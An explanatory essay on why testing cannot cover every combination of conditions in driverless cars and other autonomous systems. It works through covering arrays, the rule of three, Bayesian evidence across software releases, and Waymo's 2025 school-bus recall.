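# Untested interactions in safety-critical autonomous systems: what tests miss, and what monitoring, containment and red teams add

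## Learned components, tests and emergent behaviour

An autonomous system is a machine that carries out its task without moment-to-moment human control. Driverless cars and some aircraft are safety-critical examples, because a failure can injure or kill people. London's Docklands Light Railway has long run trains without drivers and has a good safety record. But McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Safety of Autonomy* that such railways work in a controlled setting, where barriers keep people off the tracks and signals govern the traffic. Newer machines work in uncontrolled places, such as city streets, and towards goals that nobody has fully written down.

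Safety-critical autonomous systems contain learned components, such as object detectors and motion predictors, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Engineers test these components, often very thoroughly, but a system can fail even when every part in it has passed its tests.

### From sensors to steering

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human driver. Its operating domain is the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it may run. Engineers usually divide the system's work into perception, prediction, planning and control. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, has published enough about its cars for an outsider to follow one through these stages.

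Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design in which a neural network merges data from cameras, lidar and radar over time. The cameras record colours, signs and traffic lights. Lidar, which times reflected laser pulses, gives the three-dimensional shape of the scene, and radar measures speed and works through rain and fog. The network produces a set of objects with their attributes, plus embeddings, which are strings of numbers encoding whatever else it has learned to extract. A slower vision-language model, trained on images and text together, runs alongside it for scenes that need interpretation. Waymo's example is a vehicle on fire ahead while the lane itself is free. The car could physically drive on, but should turn round or take another route.

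Both networks feed a third, which predicts where the cyclist and everyone else will go and generates trajectories for the car. A separate validation layer serves as a backstop, checking each trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. The last stage, control, turns the accepted trajectory into steering, braking and acceleration.

In Waymo's system, learned components do nearly all the work between the sensors and the trajectory. Even the validation layer is AI-based, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Other designs divide the work differently. The typical architecture in the US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) has eight separate vision components in perception alone, and its planner and controller may be learned, conventional or a mixture. Tesla replaced its old code with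 an end-to-end architecture, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. In a pure version of that design, one model turns camera pixels directly into driving commands.

Waymo has been merging its modules too, because it found dozens of specialised ones unmaintainable at scale, but it keeps explicit objects and road layouts as intermediate outputs so that they can be checked. Merging makes interactions between tasks harder to test. When one network handles both pedestrian detection and tracking, for example, the two tasks still interact, but they do so inside the network, where there is no interface at which to attach a test.

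### A specification made of examples

A conventional brake controller has a written specification that states how much force it must produce, and within how many milliseconds, for a given pedal pressure and wheel speed. A tester sets up those conditions and compares the result with the specification. The National Academies explain that the specification for a learned component is its set of training examples. This specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example for every combination of camera image and lidar scan. Safety then depends on the assumption that an input between two training examples will produce an output between theirs. This smoothness is hard to achieve with some learning methods.

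A system can also learn the wrong pattern from its training data. One system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. Because training usually minimises the average error, it tends to improve accuracy in common situations by allowing more mistakes in rare ones, which is a bad trade-off if the rare situations are the ones in which people get hurt.

Developers cannot simply write the missing specification by hand, partly because nobody knows how to define an image that contains a car in terms of pixels, and partly because developers intend more than they write down. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, a study of automated driving and its regulation, call this difference between intended and specified functionality the semantic gap. A person driving from York to London fills in the details on the way, whereas the machine has only what its developers specified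 or showed it.

Engineers can add a novelty detector, a component that raises an alarm when an input is unlike the training data. To test it, they hold back some known novelties and count how many it detects. The test assumes that these novelties resemble the ones the system will meet on the road, and the National Academies concede that no one can check this assumption before deployment.

### What each kind of test can reveal

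Component tests run one part of the system alone on data not used to train it. They measure how often a detector misses a pedestrian in rain, whether it is right 99 per cent of the time when it reports 99 per cent confidence, and whether changing the background changes its output. They do not measure how the planner behaves when the detector misses a pedestrian.

Integration tests connect the components and check what passes between them, such as whether the planner slows the car when the detector's confidence drops, or whether two modules agree on the age of a measurement. These tests are good at exposing mismatched assumptions, provided that someone thought to test the connection.

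Simulation runs the whole driving software in an artificial world. In open-loop simulation the software drives through a recording, so the other cars don't react to what it does, whereas in closed-loop simulation they do. Simulation is the cheapest way to reach rare events. Waymo (2026), for example, describes a generator of artificial scenes that can produce a tornado or an encounter with an elephant. But a model also generates the reactions of the simulated traffic, and a component that does well on simulated data can do worse on real data. Waymo also derives its driver, its simulator and its "critic", the model that grades the driving, from a single foundation model, which it presents as a strength. If the foundation model represents a kind of scene badly, the driver could mishandle that scene, the simulator could fail to generate it and the critic could miss the driver's mistakes. No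 one has shown this to be a real problem at Waymo.

Track tests use the real vehicle on a closed course. They include physical effects that simulations approximate, such as tyre and brake behaviour, sensor glare and hardware delays, and they let staff stage hazards without endangering the public. They cover only the few situations that staff have arranged.

Road tests expose vehicles to situations nobody arranged, but a safety driver may step in before an awkward situation has time to develop. Waymo argues that only driverless miles reveal the problems that humans and simulations mask. It has an obvious interest in saying so, having driven more of those miles than almost anyone, but the argument is plausible. It is also uncomfortable, because it implies that some failures will first appear among the public. Even a driverless fleet cannot encounter every combination of conditions.

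Regulators seem to have drawn a similar conclusion. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. The proposal requires a combination of virtual, track and real-world testing, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The session report on GlobalAutoRegs says that a co-chair of the drafting group explained in March that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on pass/fail tests.

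### Two correct features that conflict

A driverless car might have two features. When its microphones pick up a siren behind it, the car pulls over to the kerb and stops until the siren has passed. The car also never stands in a marked keep-clear zone, and if it is in one, it drives forward until it is out. The siren team tests its feature on ordinary streets, the keep-clear team tests on quiet days, and both features work.

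Now the car passes a fire station with a long keep-clear zone in front, just as an engine pulls out behind it. The car moves to the kerb and stops, then sets off again because it is in a keep-clear zone. The siren is still behind it, so it pulls over again. The car keeps repeating this, moving in and out of the fire engine's path and slowing it to a crawl.

This is an interaction failure, which occurs only when two or more conditions, each harmless alone, are present together. The weaving is emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour of the whole system that no component was designed to produce and that component tests do not show. The two conditions are also correlated, because sirens are common outside fire stations. An engineer who multiplied the two small probabilities would therefore badly underestimate the risk.

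John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, gives the logic of such cases in his slides *On Emergent Misbehavior*. Let A be the component that moves the car, B the siren feature and C the keep-clear feature. Let P be the property "the car gets out of the way and stays there" and Q the property "the car does not stand in a keep-clear zone". Write ‖ for "running together with" and ⊢ for "guarantees". The developers have established

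A ‖ B ⊢ P  and  A ‖ C ⊢ Q.

If components A and B together satisfy property P, it does not follow that A ‖ B ‖ C ⊢ P, because C can disturb what A and B do together even when it behaves exactly as its designers intended. Rushby says this is why the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only complete aeroplanes and engines. He adds that a system can also fail when every property its developers checked holds, because it lacks another property that nobody thought to require.

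NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed this way. Unfolding its legs during descent produced a spurious signal, as expected. The software's engineers had been told that this signal would mean touchdown, so the software treated it as touchdown and shut off the engines too early. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, stress that the legs, software and engines all met their requirements.

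In its guidance page *Controlling interactions between components*, the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy asks developers to identify and manage unsafe interactions. But the entry on approaches for demonstrating that they have done so reads "To be determined".

### What combines

At the imaginary fire station only components combined. On real roads, change, failure and organisational response join them.

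Changes reach a fleet mostly through releases, which are versions of the software put into service across all its vehicles. If the siren feature shipped in March and the keep-clear feature in June, the March test results are still accurate for the March software, but they don't cover a car with both features. Waymo retrains its models continuously, so its earlier test results routinely go out of date in this way. Leveson and colleagues observe that the organisations famous for their safety records, such as air traffic control, have had unusually stable technology. A company that competes on innovation cannot rely on that stability.

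Failure means that something breaks, such as a sensor, a data link or a city's power supply. Designers therefore give the car a safe stop, which standards call the minimal risk condition, for when it cannot continue. One car stopped in a side street may be harmless, but thirty stopped at one junction may seriously obstruct traffic. Thirty can stop together through a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several parts or vehicles at once. Duplicate parts are weak protection against such failures. The space shuttle Challenger had a second O-ring to back up the first, but the failure of the first caused the second to fail.

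Organisational response covers what people do after something has gone wrong. These people include remote assistants, who give information or advice to a vehicle that requests it, and managers, police officers and regulators. Burton and McDermid therefore look for causes in management and governance as well as in the machine.

The sociologist Charles Perrow describes an example from the nuclear industry in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981). In September 1977 a relief valve failed at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators cut back the emergency cooling water because pressure was rising in one vessel, although it was falling in the reactor core. The plant was running at about nine per cent of capacity and escaped damage. Engineers at the reactor's builder, Babcock and Wilcox, wrote a memo urging that other plants be warned. The memo stalled in a customer-service department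 that was concerned with a different risk. In 1979 the operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania also cut back the cooling water, which made a serious accident worse.

### Perrow, Leveson and a doubtful word

Perrow argued that staff assign priorities to hundreds of warnings and that only hindsight shows which one mattered, so he did not blame bad communication. He considered Three Mile Island a "normal accident", one that was bound to happen sooner or later because the system combined interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in unplanned or unfamiliar sequences that operators cannot see or cannot immediately understand. Tight coupling means that a disturbance in one part spreads quickly to others, leaving little time to intervene. Backup systems give limited protection because each one adds complexity.

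Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, accepts much of Perrow's analysis but rejects his fatalism about accidents. Perrow placed nuclear weapons and aircraft among the most dangerous combinations of complexity and coupling. Leveson and colleagues reply that no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than sixty years, and that commercial aircraft have few accidents. They argue that Perrow mistakenly treated coupling as a fact about an industry, when it is largely a choice by designers. Air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling, with separate sectors, limited handovers and wide gaps between aircraft.

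Their own account treats safety as a control problem. Reliability is the probability that a component meets its specification, whereas safety is freedom from unacceptable losses and is a property only of the whole system. An accident happens when nothing enforces a constraint that the whole system must respect, such as "the engines stay on until the lander is on the ground". This is often because a controller, human or automatic, has a false model of the process it controls, as the Mars lander's software and the operators at Three Mile Island did. This theory seems the more useful one for driverless cars, because engineers can use it to list the constraints and check who or what enforces each one, including after an update.

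Some critics would go further and stop invoking complexity altogether. Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, concludes that management failures readily explain even Perrow's main example. Rushby suspects that "emergence" is "more glitter than substance". A traffic jam follows from the rule that cars in heavy traffic cannot overtake, and looks emergent only when that rule is left out. Rushby attributes emergent misbehaviour to ignorance of the requirements, of what each component can do, or of how the components interact.

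This is right as a warning against excuses. Two teams might have found the fire-station conflict in an afternoon by reading each other's requirements, and a company that blamed "emergence" afterwards would deserve little sympathy. But the difficulty is that teams don't know about such conflicts beforehand, and Rushby himself thinks widespread emergent misbehaviour is inevitable. Calling a behaviour emergent means that component tests did not show it. Whether competent engineers should have found it by other means is a separate question that should be settled case by case.

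### Methods for what tests leave over

A runtime monitor checks a component during operation and signals when its output should not be trusted. Containment limits what a component can do or where it can run, so that its failure does no harm. In one form of containment, called runtime assurance, a simpler, trusted controller takes over when a monitor detects danger. A red team tries to make the system fail in order to find dangerous combinations before they cause an accident. It is independent if the developer does not control its scope, findings or pay. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It gives regulators and sceptical colleagues specific claims to challenge.

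## Why no finite test suite covers every combination

Suppose that a driverless car has twelve components, each of which can be working, degraded or failed. Suppose also that twenty features of its surroundings matter, such as rain, light and traffic density, and that engineers sort each of them into four levels. The number of different situations is then

3¹² × 4²⁰ = 531,441 × 1,099,511,627,776 ≈ 5.8 × 10¹⁷.

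A test rig running a million tests a second would take about 18,500 years to try every combination. A thousand such rigs would take 18.5 years, but adding two components and three environmental factors would multiply the number of combinations by 3² × 4³ = 576, and the thousand rigs would then need more than 10,000 years.

So nobody can test even this crude model of a car exhaustively. Most of those tests would be wasted effort anyway. In the imaginary fire station example, a siren and a keep-clear zone were enough to make the car weave, whatever the weather.

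### Covering arrays

If a failure needs only two conditions, a test suite need not contain every combination. It must contain every pair. Take three factors with two levels each, which makes eight combinations. Four tests are enough to include every pair of levels:

| Test | Road | Light | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dry | day | clean |
| 2 | dry | night | dirty |
| 3 | wet | day | dirty |
| 4 | wet | night | clean |

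Any two columns contain all four pairs of values, so a failure that needs a wet road and a dirty camera will occur in test 3. None of the four tests combines a wet road, darkness and a dirty camera, so a failure that needs all three will not occur.

This kind of table is called a covering array. A pairwise array contains every pair of values, and a t-way array contains every combination of values for any t factors. If t or fewer of the listed conditions are enough to trigger a failure, at least one test is guaranteed to trigger it. A failure that needs more than t conditions is triggered only if a test happens to combine them.

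The size of an array depends mainly on t. Let there be k factors with v levels each. Any t of them have vᵗ combinations, and one test can contain only one of these, so the array needs at least vᵗ tests. An upper limit comes from imagining tests chosen at random. One random test contains a given t-way combination with probability 1/vᵗ, so N random tests all miss it with probability (1 − 1/vᵗ)ᴺ. There are C(k,t) × vᵗ combinations to cover, where C(k,t) is the number of ways to choose t factors from k. The expected number of missed combinations is therefore

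C(k,t) × vᵗ × (1 − 1/vᵗ)ᴺ.

Once N is large enough to bring this average below one, some set of N tests must miss nothing at all. That happens at roughly N = vᵗ × ln(C(k,t) × vᵗ). The number of factors appears only inside the logarithm, so adding factors is cheap, while each increase in t multiplies the work several times. For the imaginary car, treating all 32 factors as if they had four levels, the limits are:

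| Conditions covered together (t) | Tests needed, at least | Tests needed, at most about |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 140 |
| 3 | 64 | 805 |
| 4 | 256 | 4,100 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 19,600 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 90,200 |

The fast rig would run the six-way array in a tenth of a second. A realistic simulator that took five minutes per test would need about 7,500 hours, or roughly a day on three hundred machines. NIST, the US standards institute, distributes a tool that generates two-way to six-way test sets that are a practical size for most applications.

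### How many conditions a real failure needs

Six-way coverage would be enough if no failure needed more than six conditions. For evidence, Richard Kuhn and his colleagues at NIST examined records of real software failures, including fifteen years of medical device recalls, and counted the conditions that had to coincide. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) gives the example of a device that failed when its altitude adjustment was 0 metres and its total flow volume was below 2.2 litres per minute, though neither condition caused a failure alone.

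Across the studies, one or two parameters cause most failures, and progressively fewer failures need three or more. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2016) call this pattern the interaction rule in *Combinatorial Testing for Cybersecurity and Reliability*. According to NIST's *Our Research Program*, none or almost none of the failures in thousands of reports needed more than six parameters. Pairwise tests alone can still miss many faults. Estimates of the share they can find range from 50 to 97 per cent, according to LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing*.

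This regularity is useful, but it is based on failures that somebody noticed and explained. A fault that needed nine conditions would very rarely cause a failure, and investigators might never identify all nine, so the records probably underrepresent such faults.

In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) argued that if every fault can be triggered by some combination of n or fewer parameters, testing all n-way combinations is effectively the same as testing everything. Kuhn and colleagues limited this claim to software whose behaviour does not depend on complex sequences of events and whose variables have a small set of discrete values, and an automated driving system meets neither condition.

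### What learned components do to the guarantee

The levels in a covering array are labels that engineers choose. A tester can set rain to "heavy", but the detector receives millions of pixel values, and it may find a pedestrian in one heavy-rain image and miss her in the next. Covering "heavy rain at night" once tests only one of the enormous number of inputs that fit that description. An engineer can load a bridge to its limit and infer that it will carry lighter loads. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that testers can't make this kind of inference about software, because its failures come from specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than from too much of some identifiable stress. They were writing about conventional programs, but the inference is no easier for learned components, whose developers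 can only hope for smooth behaviour between training examples.

An array also covers only combinations of the factors on its list. The siren team in the earlier example would have had no reason to list keep-clear zones, since its feature had nothing to do with road markings. An unlisted factor stays at whatever value the test site happens to have, so a team can complete the array without ever testing the dangerous value.

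The order of events multiplies the number of cases again. Twelve events can happen in 12! (about 479 million) orders, and the array treats all of them as one combination. Order matters in a car because networks that merge sensor data over time carry information forward, so how the car interprets a cyclist now depends partly on whether a van hid her two seconds ago.

Even when a test produces the dangerous combination, someone or something has to recognise the output as wrong. Testers call the source of the expected output a test oracle. A brake controller's specification can serve as one, but a driverless car approaching a confused junction may have several acceptable options, with none specified in advance as correct. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a case in which a safety monitor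 overrides the car's plan and brakes, and nothing bad happens. The safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary. Analysts must reconstruct what would have happened without it, including how other road users would have reacted, and the answer depends on their simulation model.

NIST notes that combinatorial methods can find a significant number of faults without a conventional oracle, and testers don't need an expert to interpret a collision in simulation. Covering arrays are also still the right tool for the parts of the car that resemble the software NIST studied. Software version, operating mode, failed sensor and lost data link are discrete and easy to list, so a company would have little excuse for not testing all their three-way combinations. But even with covering arrays, a finished test suite cannot prove that the whole car is safe.

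### The rule of three

A tester who cannot cover every combination can still sample them by driving the car on ordinary roads. Conditions there, including ones nobody has listed, combine in roughly the same proportions as the car will meet later. Sampling gives an estimate of how often the car fails, but it cannot guarantee that the car won't fail.

Let p be the probability of failure in one trial, and suppose that n independent trials have produced no failure. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5 per cent chance of the clean record satisfies

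(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure probability is about 1 per cent after 300 emergency stops without a failure. This means that a car with a failure probability above 1 per cent would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing all 300 tests, not that this car has a 95 per cent chance of being that good. The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, that they resemble later use, and that the failure probability stays the same throughout.

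The RAND report *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to road deaths, treating each mile as a trial. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a driverless car caused no more deaths per mile than human drivers, a developer would have to drive it 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

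That is the best case, because it assumes no deaths. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would require about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, which the same hundred cars would take 400 years to drive. The task gets harder as cars get safer, since there are fewer failures to count. Rates of more common events are much easier to demonstrate. With 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the rule of three requires only about four million miles without an injury, and Kalra and Paddock accepted that a developer could demonstrate injury and crash rates by test driving.

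Derek Jones, a software engineer, called the 400-year figure silly in a mailing-list discussion in December 2025. He asked why anyone should assume only a hundred cars, when 100,000 cars driven for an hour on 250 days a year would cover the distance in fourteen years. Lorenzo Strigini replied (Strigini 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*) that the RAND calculation concerned the evidence available before anyone permits mass operation. A regulator certifying a new airliner must likewise decide whether it will be one of the rare unsafe types, even though most large airliners have turned out to be safe. Jones was right that large fleets gather miles quickly, but the evidence was supposed to come before a fleet of 100,000 was allowed to operate.

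### What a release does to the miles

The rule of three applies only if the system stays the same, and driverless cars change constantly. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that road tests support a reliability claim only for the software version tested.

In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (October 2025), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week. Suppose, for illustration, that a company driving this much releases new software every six weeks. Each version then covers twelve million miles. If nobody dies in that time, the upper bound on the death rate is 3 ÷ 12 million, or 25 per 100 million miles, which is 23 times the human rate. To reach 275 million miles on one version, the company would have to keep its software unchanged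 for more than two and a half years.

Driving more miles each week lowers the bound and shortens the freeze only in proportion. Waymo reported in 2026 that it was driving over four million miles a week. At that pace, six weeks of driving would lower the bound to about eleven times the human rate, and the freeze would last sixteen months.

Fleet mileage gives much better evidence about common kinds of crash. Waymo's cars have about 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers on comparable streets. Over twelve million miles, we would therefore expect about 8 injury crashes at Waymo's usual rate and about 45 at the human rate. If a release made the cars broadly as dangerous as human drivers, the company would know within weeks. But a release that failed only in one unusual situation could easily complete its six weeks without that fault causing a crash.

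Most updates probably leave most behaviour unchanged, but it is hard to know which ones do. Even an update that changes a few lines or retrains one network therefore casts doubt on the evidence from all earlier miles. Littlewood and Strigini observe that most models of software repair assume every fix works, but a bad fix can introduce a new fault, with no limit on the harm it may do. The only way they see to gain confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time afterwards without a failure. In some large, old systems, the next fix is as likely to make the software worse as to make it better. The next section describes an update that changed how Waymo's cars behaved around stopped school buses.

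### Two older results from aviation

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft long before they faced it with cars. The best-known safety target for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. This is less strict than it sounds, because a fleet of a thousand aircraft that met it would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure in thirty years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

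Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated at NASA how much testing it would take to confirm a similar target. They assumed a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight, or an average of 10¹⁰ hours between failures. One copy would take 1.14 million years of testing, on average, to fail once. Testing ten thousand copies at the same time would still take 114 years, and a single failure is far too few for a reliable estimate.

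Butler and Finelli then examined reliability growth models, a popular way to avoid testing the final version of a program from scratch. These models use the record of past bugs to predict how reliable the program will be after the next repair. In one NASA experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.00077 after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended this trend and found that the program would reach the aviation target after 23 repairs, but the 23rd bug would be so rare that testers would need about 340,000 years to find it. Even if the trend held, a growth model would not make the testing short enough to be practical.

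Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking what a clean record should lead someone to expect. For an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and has watched it run for t₀ hours without failure, the probability that it runs for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. After a thousand hours without a failure, an observer can therefore assign a 50% chance to another thousand without one. To assign the same chance to a billion hours, the observer must first see a billion hours without a failure.

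Similar reasoning applies to a developer's track record. If a method has succeeded all n times it has been used, and nothing else is known about it, the expected probability of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After twenty good releases in a row, the probability that the next release will be good is 21/22, which leaves nearly a 5 per cent chance of a bad one. A company that knows a lot about its own process may fairly claim better odds, but it has to explain where the extra confidence comes from.

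Cars have an easier target than aircraft. At 25 miles per hour, the death rate for human driving is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, roughly 270 times the aircraft target of one in a billion. A large robotaxi fleet can therefore eventually gather relevant evidence about deaths, but no manufacturer could gather it before the first car carries a passenger.

### Carrying evidence across releases

Bayesian methods start with a prior, meaning what an assessor believes before seeing the evidence, and update it as the miles accumulate. But with few or no failures in the data, the prior largely determines the answer. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, therefore use conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a few defensible beliefs, and the method finds the least favourable prior consistent with them.

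In their main example, the developer aims at a death rate ε a hundred times better than the human rate p, and the assessor believes with probability θ that the car achieves it. The least favourable prior then puts θ on a car that only just meets the aim, and the rest on a car only just worse than a human driver. After n miles without a death, the odds in favour of the better car are approximately

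θ/(1 − θ) × e^((p − ε)n).

An assessor who wants 95 per cent confidence needs odds of 19 to 1. If θ is 90 per cent, the odds are already 9 to 1 before any driving, so the driving only has to roughly double them, which takes 69 million miles. If θ is 10 per cent, the odds start at 1 to 9 and the requirement rises to 476 million miles, far above RAND's 275 million. Strigini, one of the paper's co-authors, says that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on the confidence one could have before it.

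For a new release, Zhao and colleagues add a belief that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has driven its 69 million miles without a death. The further miles required of the new version are then:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death | Time at two million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | none | none |
| 99 per cent | about 19 million | about 10 weeks |
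| 80 per cent | about 170 million | about 85 weeks |

So one per cent doubt about an update requires more driving than the illustrative six-week cycle provides. With 20 per cent doubt, the new version needs more miles than the old one did. This is because the assessor had independent reasons to think the old version met its target, but has only the comparison with the old version to go on for the new one.

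Later work has made it more practical to carry operational evidence over to a new context, but the evidence counts for much less there. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) studies an unchanged car that moves from winter to summer driving. In its example, an assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. A thousand winter scenarios without failure then replace about 120 summer scenarios, and further winter driving adds less and less. The paper leaves changes to the software for later work.

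These methods also need detailed records. Salako and Muhammad consider logs that show a safety monitor was wrong but not whether it intervened needlessly or missed a real hazard. They find that an assessor can draw dangerously optimistic conclusions from such logs, even when trying to use them cautiously.

Bayesian methods let a company use earlier evidence when it assesses a new release, rather than start from nothing. The company must still justify its confidence in the car before driving and its confidence that an update did no harm. Zhao and colleagues suggest that confidence before driving could rest on simple safety subsystems, perhaps without machine learning, that engineers can verify by conventional means. This is harder to justify for a company whose safety layer is itself learned, as Waymo's is. Confidence in an update depends on tests of that update, which again can't cover every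 combination.

### Waymo's record

The strongest practical reply to this arithmetic is that Waymo, the largest driverless fleet in the United States, has a very good safety record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Compared with average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas, they had 82 per cent fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95 per cent fewer that caused serious injury or death. They had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with the 93 expected of human drivers.

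These are the company's own calculations, but outsiders can check them. The crash data come from reports that federal rules require, and Waymo publishes the data behind its results. It adjusts the human figures for the districts where its cars drive most. The comparison has weaknesses, such as a correction for injuries that human drivers never report to the police, and no adjustment for time of day. These weaknesses are too small to account for an 82 per cent difference. Airbag deployments, which Waymo does not correct for under-reporting, fell by the same proportion.

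Waymo's total is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but it does not meet the conditions of RAND's test, which required one unchanged system and no deaths. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases. It says that separating them would weaken the statistics, which is true, but this also means that the evidence for any single release is weaker than the pooled evidence. Waymo also says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. Its benchmarks cover surface streets but not freeways.

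On the streets where Waymo has operated, its cars have injured far fewer people than average human drivers would have, and chance cannot account for the difference. Well over half of the miles were driven after July 2025, so the result does not come mainly from old software. For judging whether robotaxis have made those streets safer so far, this record is much better evidence than any calculation about hypothetical fleets.

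A single hazard can go unnoticed in such an average. If Waymo's cars had every time mishandled a situation that occurs once in two million miles, they would have failed about 136 times in 271 million miles. If one in a hundred of those failures caused a serious injury, that would add one or two serious crashes. Human drivers would have had about 58 serious crashes over that distance and Waymo had about 3, so the reduction would fall from 95 per cent to roughly 92.

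Some failures don't appear in crash statistics. When NHTSA opened its investigation into how Waymo's cars behaved around stopped school buses, the file listed no crashes or injuries. A car that blocks a fire engine may also harm someone who is not mentioned in any crash report. And a rate per mile counts failures as separate events, so it poorly describes a fault that stops many cars at once.

For a particular hazard, the n in the rule of three is the number of times the fleet has met that hazard on the current software. If the fleet has met it thirty times without failing, the upper bound on the probability of failure per encounter is 10 per cent, however many uneventful miles the cars drove in between. Engineers can raise n by staging the hazard or searching for it in simulation, which can expose failures much faster than random driving. But a deliberate search requires some idea of where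 to look, and it does not by itself show how often the failure will happen on the road.

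## Waymo and the stopped school buses

When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm, a stop sign hinged to its side. Every state requires other drivers to stop and wait when this happens, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped for school buses and then drove past them while the arm was still out. Waymo traced this to an update in a different part of the software.

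### What the August release changed

The fullest account of the fault is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo wrote. It involves two parts of the automated driving system. One is a set of features that keep the car from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. These features were already in the software, and Waymo says they had not caused this behaviour before. The other part predicts what other road users intend to do. The release of 20 August 2025 changed the method of prediction, and the following sequence became possible:

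1. The car meets a school bus with its red lights flashing and slows down or stops, as it should.
2. While the car waits, the software predicts what the bus and the other vehicles nearby are about to do.
3. From the new predictions, the software sometimes concludes that the car is in the way of the school bus or of another priority vehicle.
4. The features for priority vehicles take effect, and the car moves off to clear the way.
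5. The car passes the bus while the stop arm is out and children may be crossing.

Waymo has not published how the new predictions differed from the old ones. One guess is that the new method expected a loading bus to pull out sooner, so that a waiting car seemed to be blocking it.

This interaction failure is much like the imaginary one at the fire station. It is right for a car to stop for a school bus, and also to make room for a bus that is about to pull out. But the fire station failure began when a team added a feature, whereas Waymo changed the information that reached an existing feature and added none that told cars to pass school buses.

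According to the recall report, the corrected software no longer ranks moving out of another vehicle's way above staying still for a school bus. That ranking had presumably been wrong before the August release too, but the older software's predictions seldom or never brought the two rules into conflict. Those predictions protected the cars from the mistake, although no one had designed them to.

### The test that was missing

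The new prediction method would probably have passed its component tests. These tests compare predictions with what huge numbers of cars, cyclists and pedestrians then did, and Waymo presumably adopted the method because it did well. Stopped school buses are a tiny part of such data. Predicting that a loading bus will soon set off is also a small error, because it usually will. To notice the problem, the prediction team would have needed a separate score for stopped school buses and a reason to think that small errors there were dangerous.

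The features for priority vehicles would have passed their own tests too. When the software reports that the car is blocking a bus, they move the car, as their designers intended.

An integration test could have exposed the conflict even before August. A tester would place the car near a school bus with its stop arm out, make the software classify the car as blocking a priority vehicle, and check whether the car stays where it is. A pairwise covering array would include this combination of two conditions, so the enormous number of possible combinations is a poor excuse for missing it. It is harder to know that the second condition belongs on the list, because testers tend to list weather, road layouts and broken sensors, whereas the software's classification of the car as blocking another vehicle is an internal state. Engineers might have found the conflict more easily by reading the two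 rules side by side and asking which one overrides the other.

A regression test repeats old cases on new software to check that what used to work still works. Waymo could run recorded encounters with school buses through each release. Replay suits this hazard unusually well because the bus is stationary and need not react to the car. The test must continue until the stop arm folds back, since the faulty software would have passed a test that ended once the car had stopped. It also needs enough encounters. If one encounter in a hundred triggers the fault, the rule of three calls for about 300 replays to have a 95 per cent chance of revealing it, whereas thirty replays have only a 26 per cent chance. Neither Waymo nor NHTSA has published how often the fault occurred.

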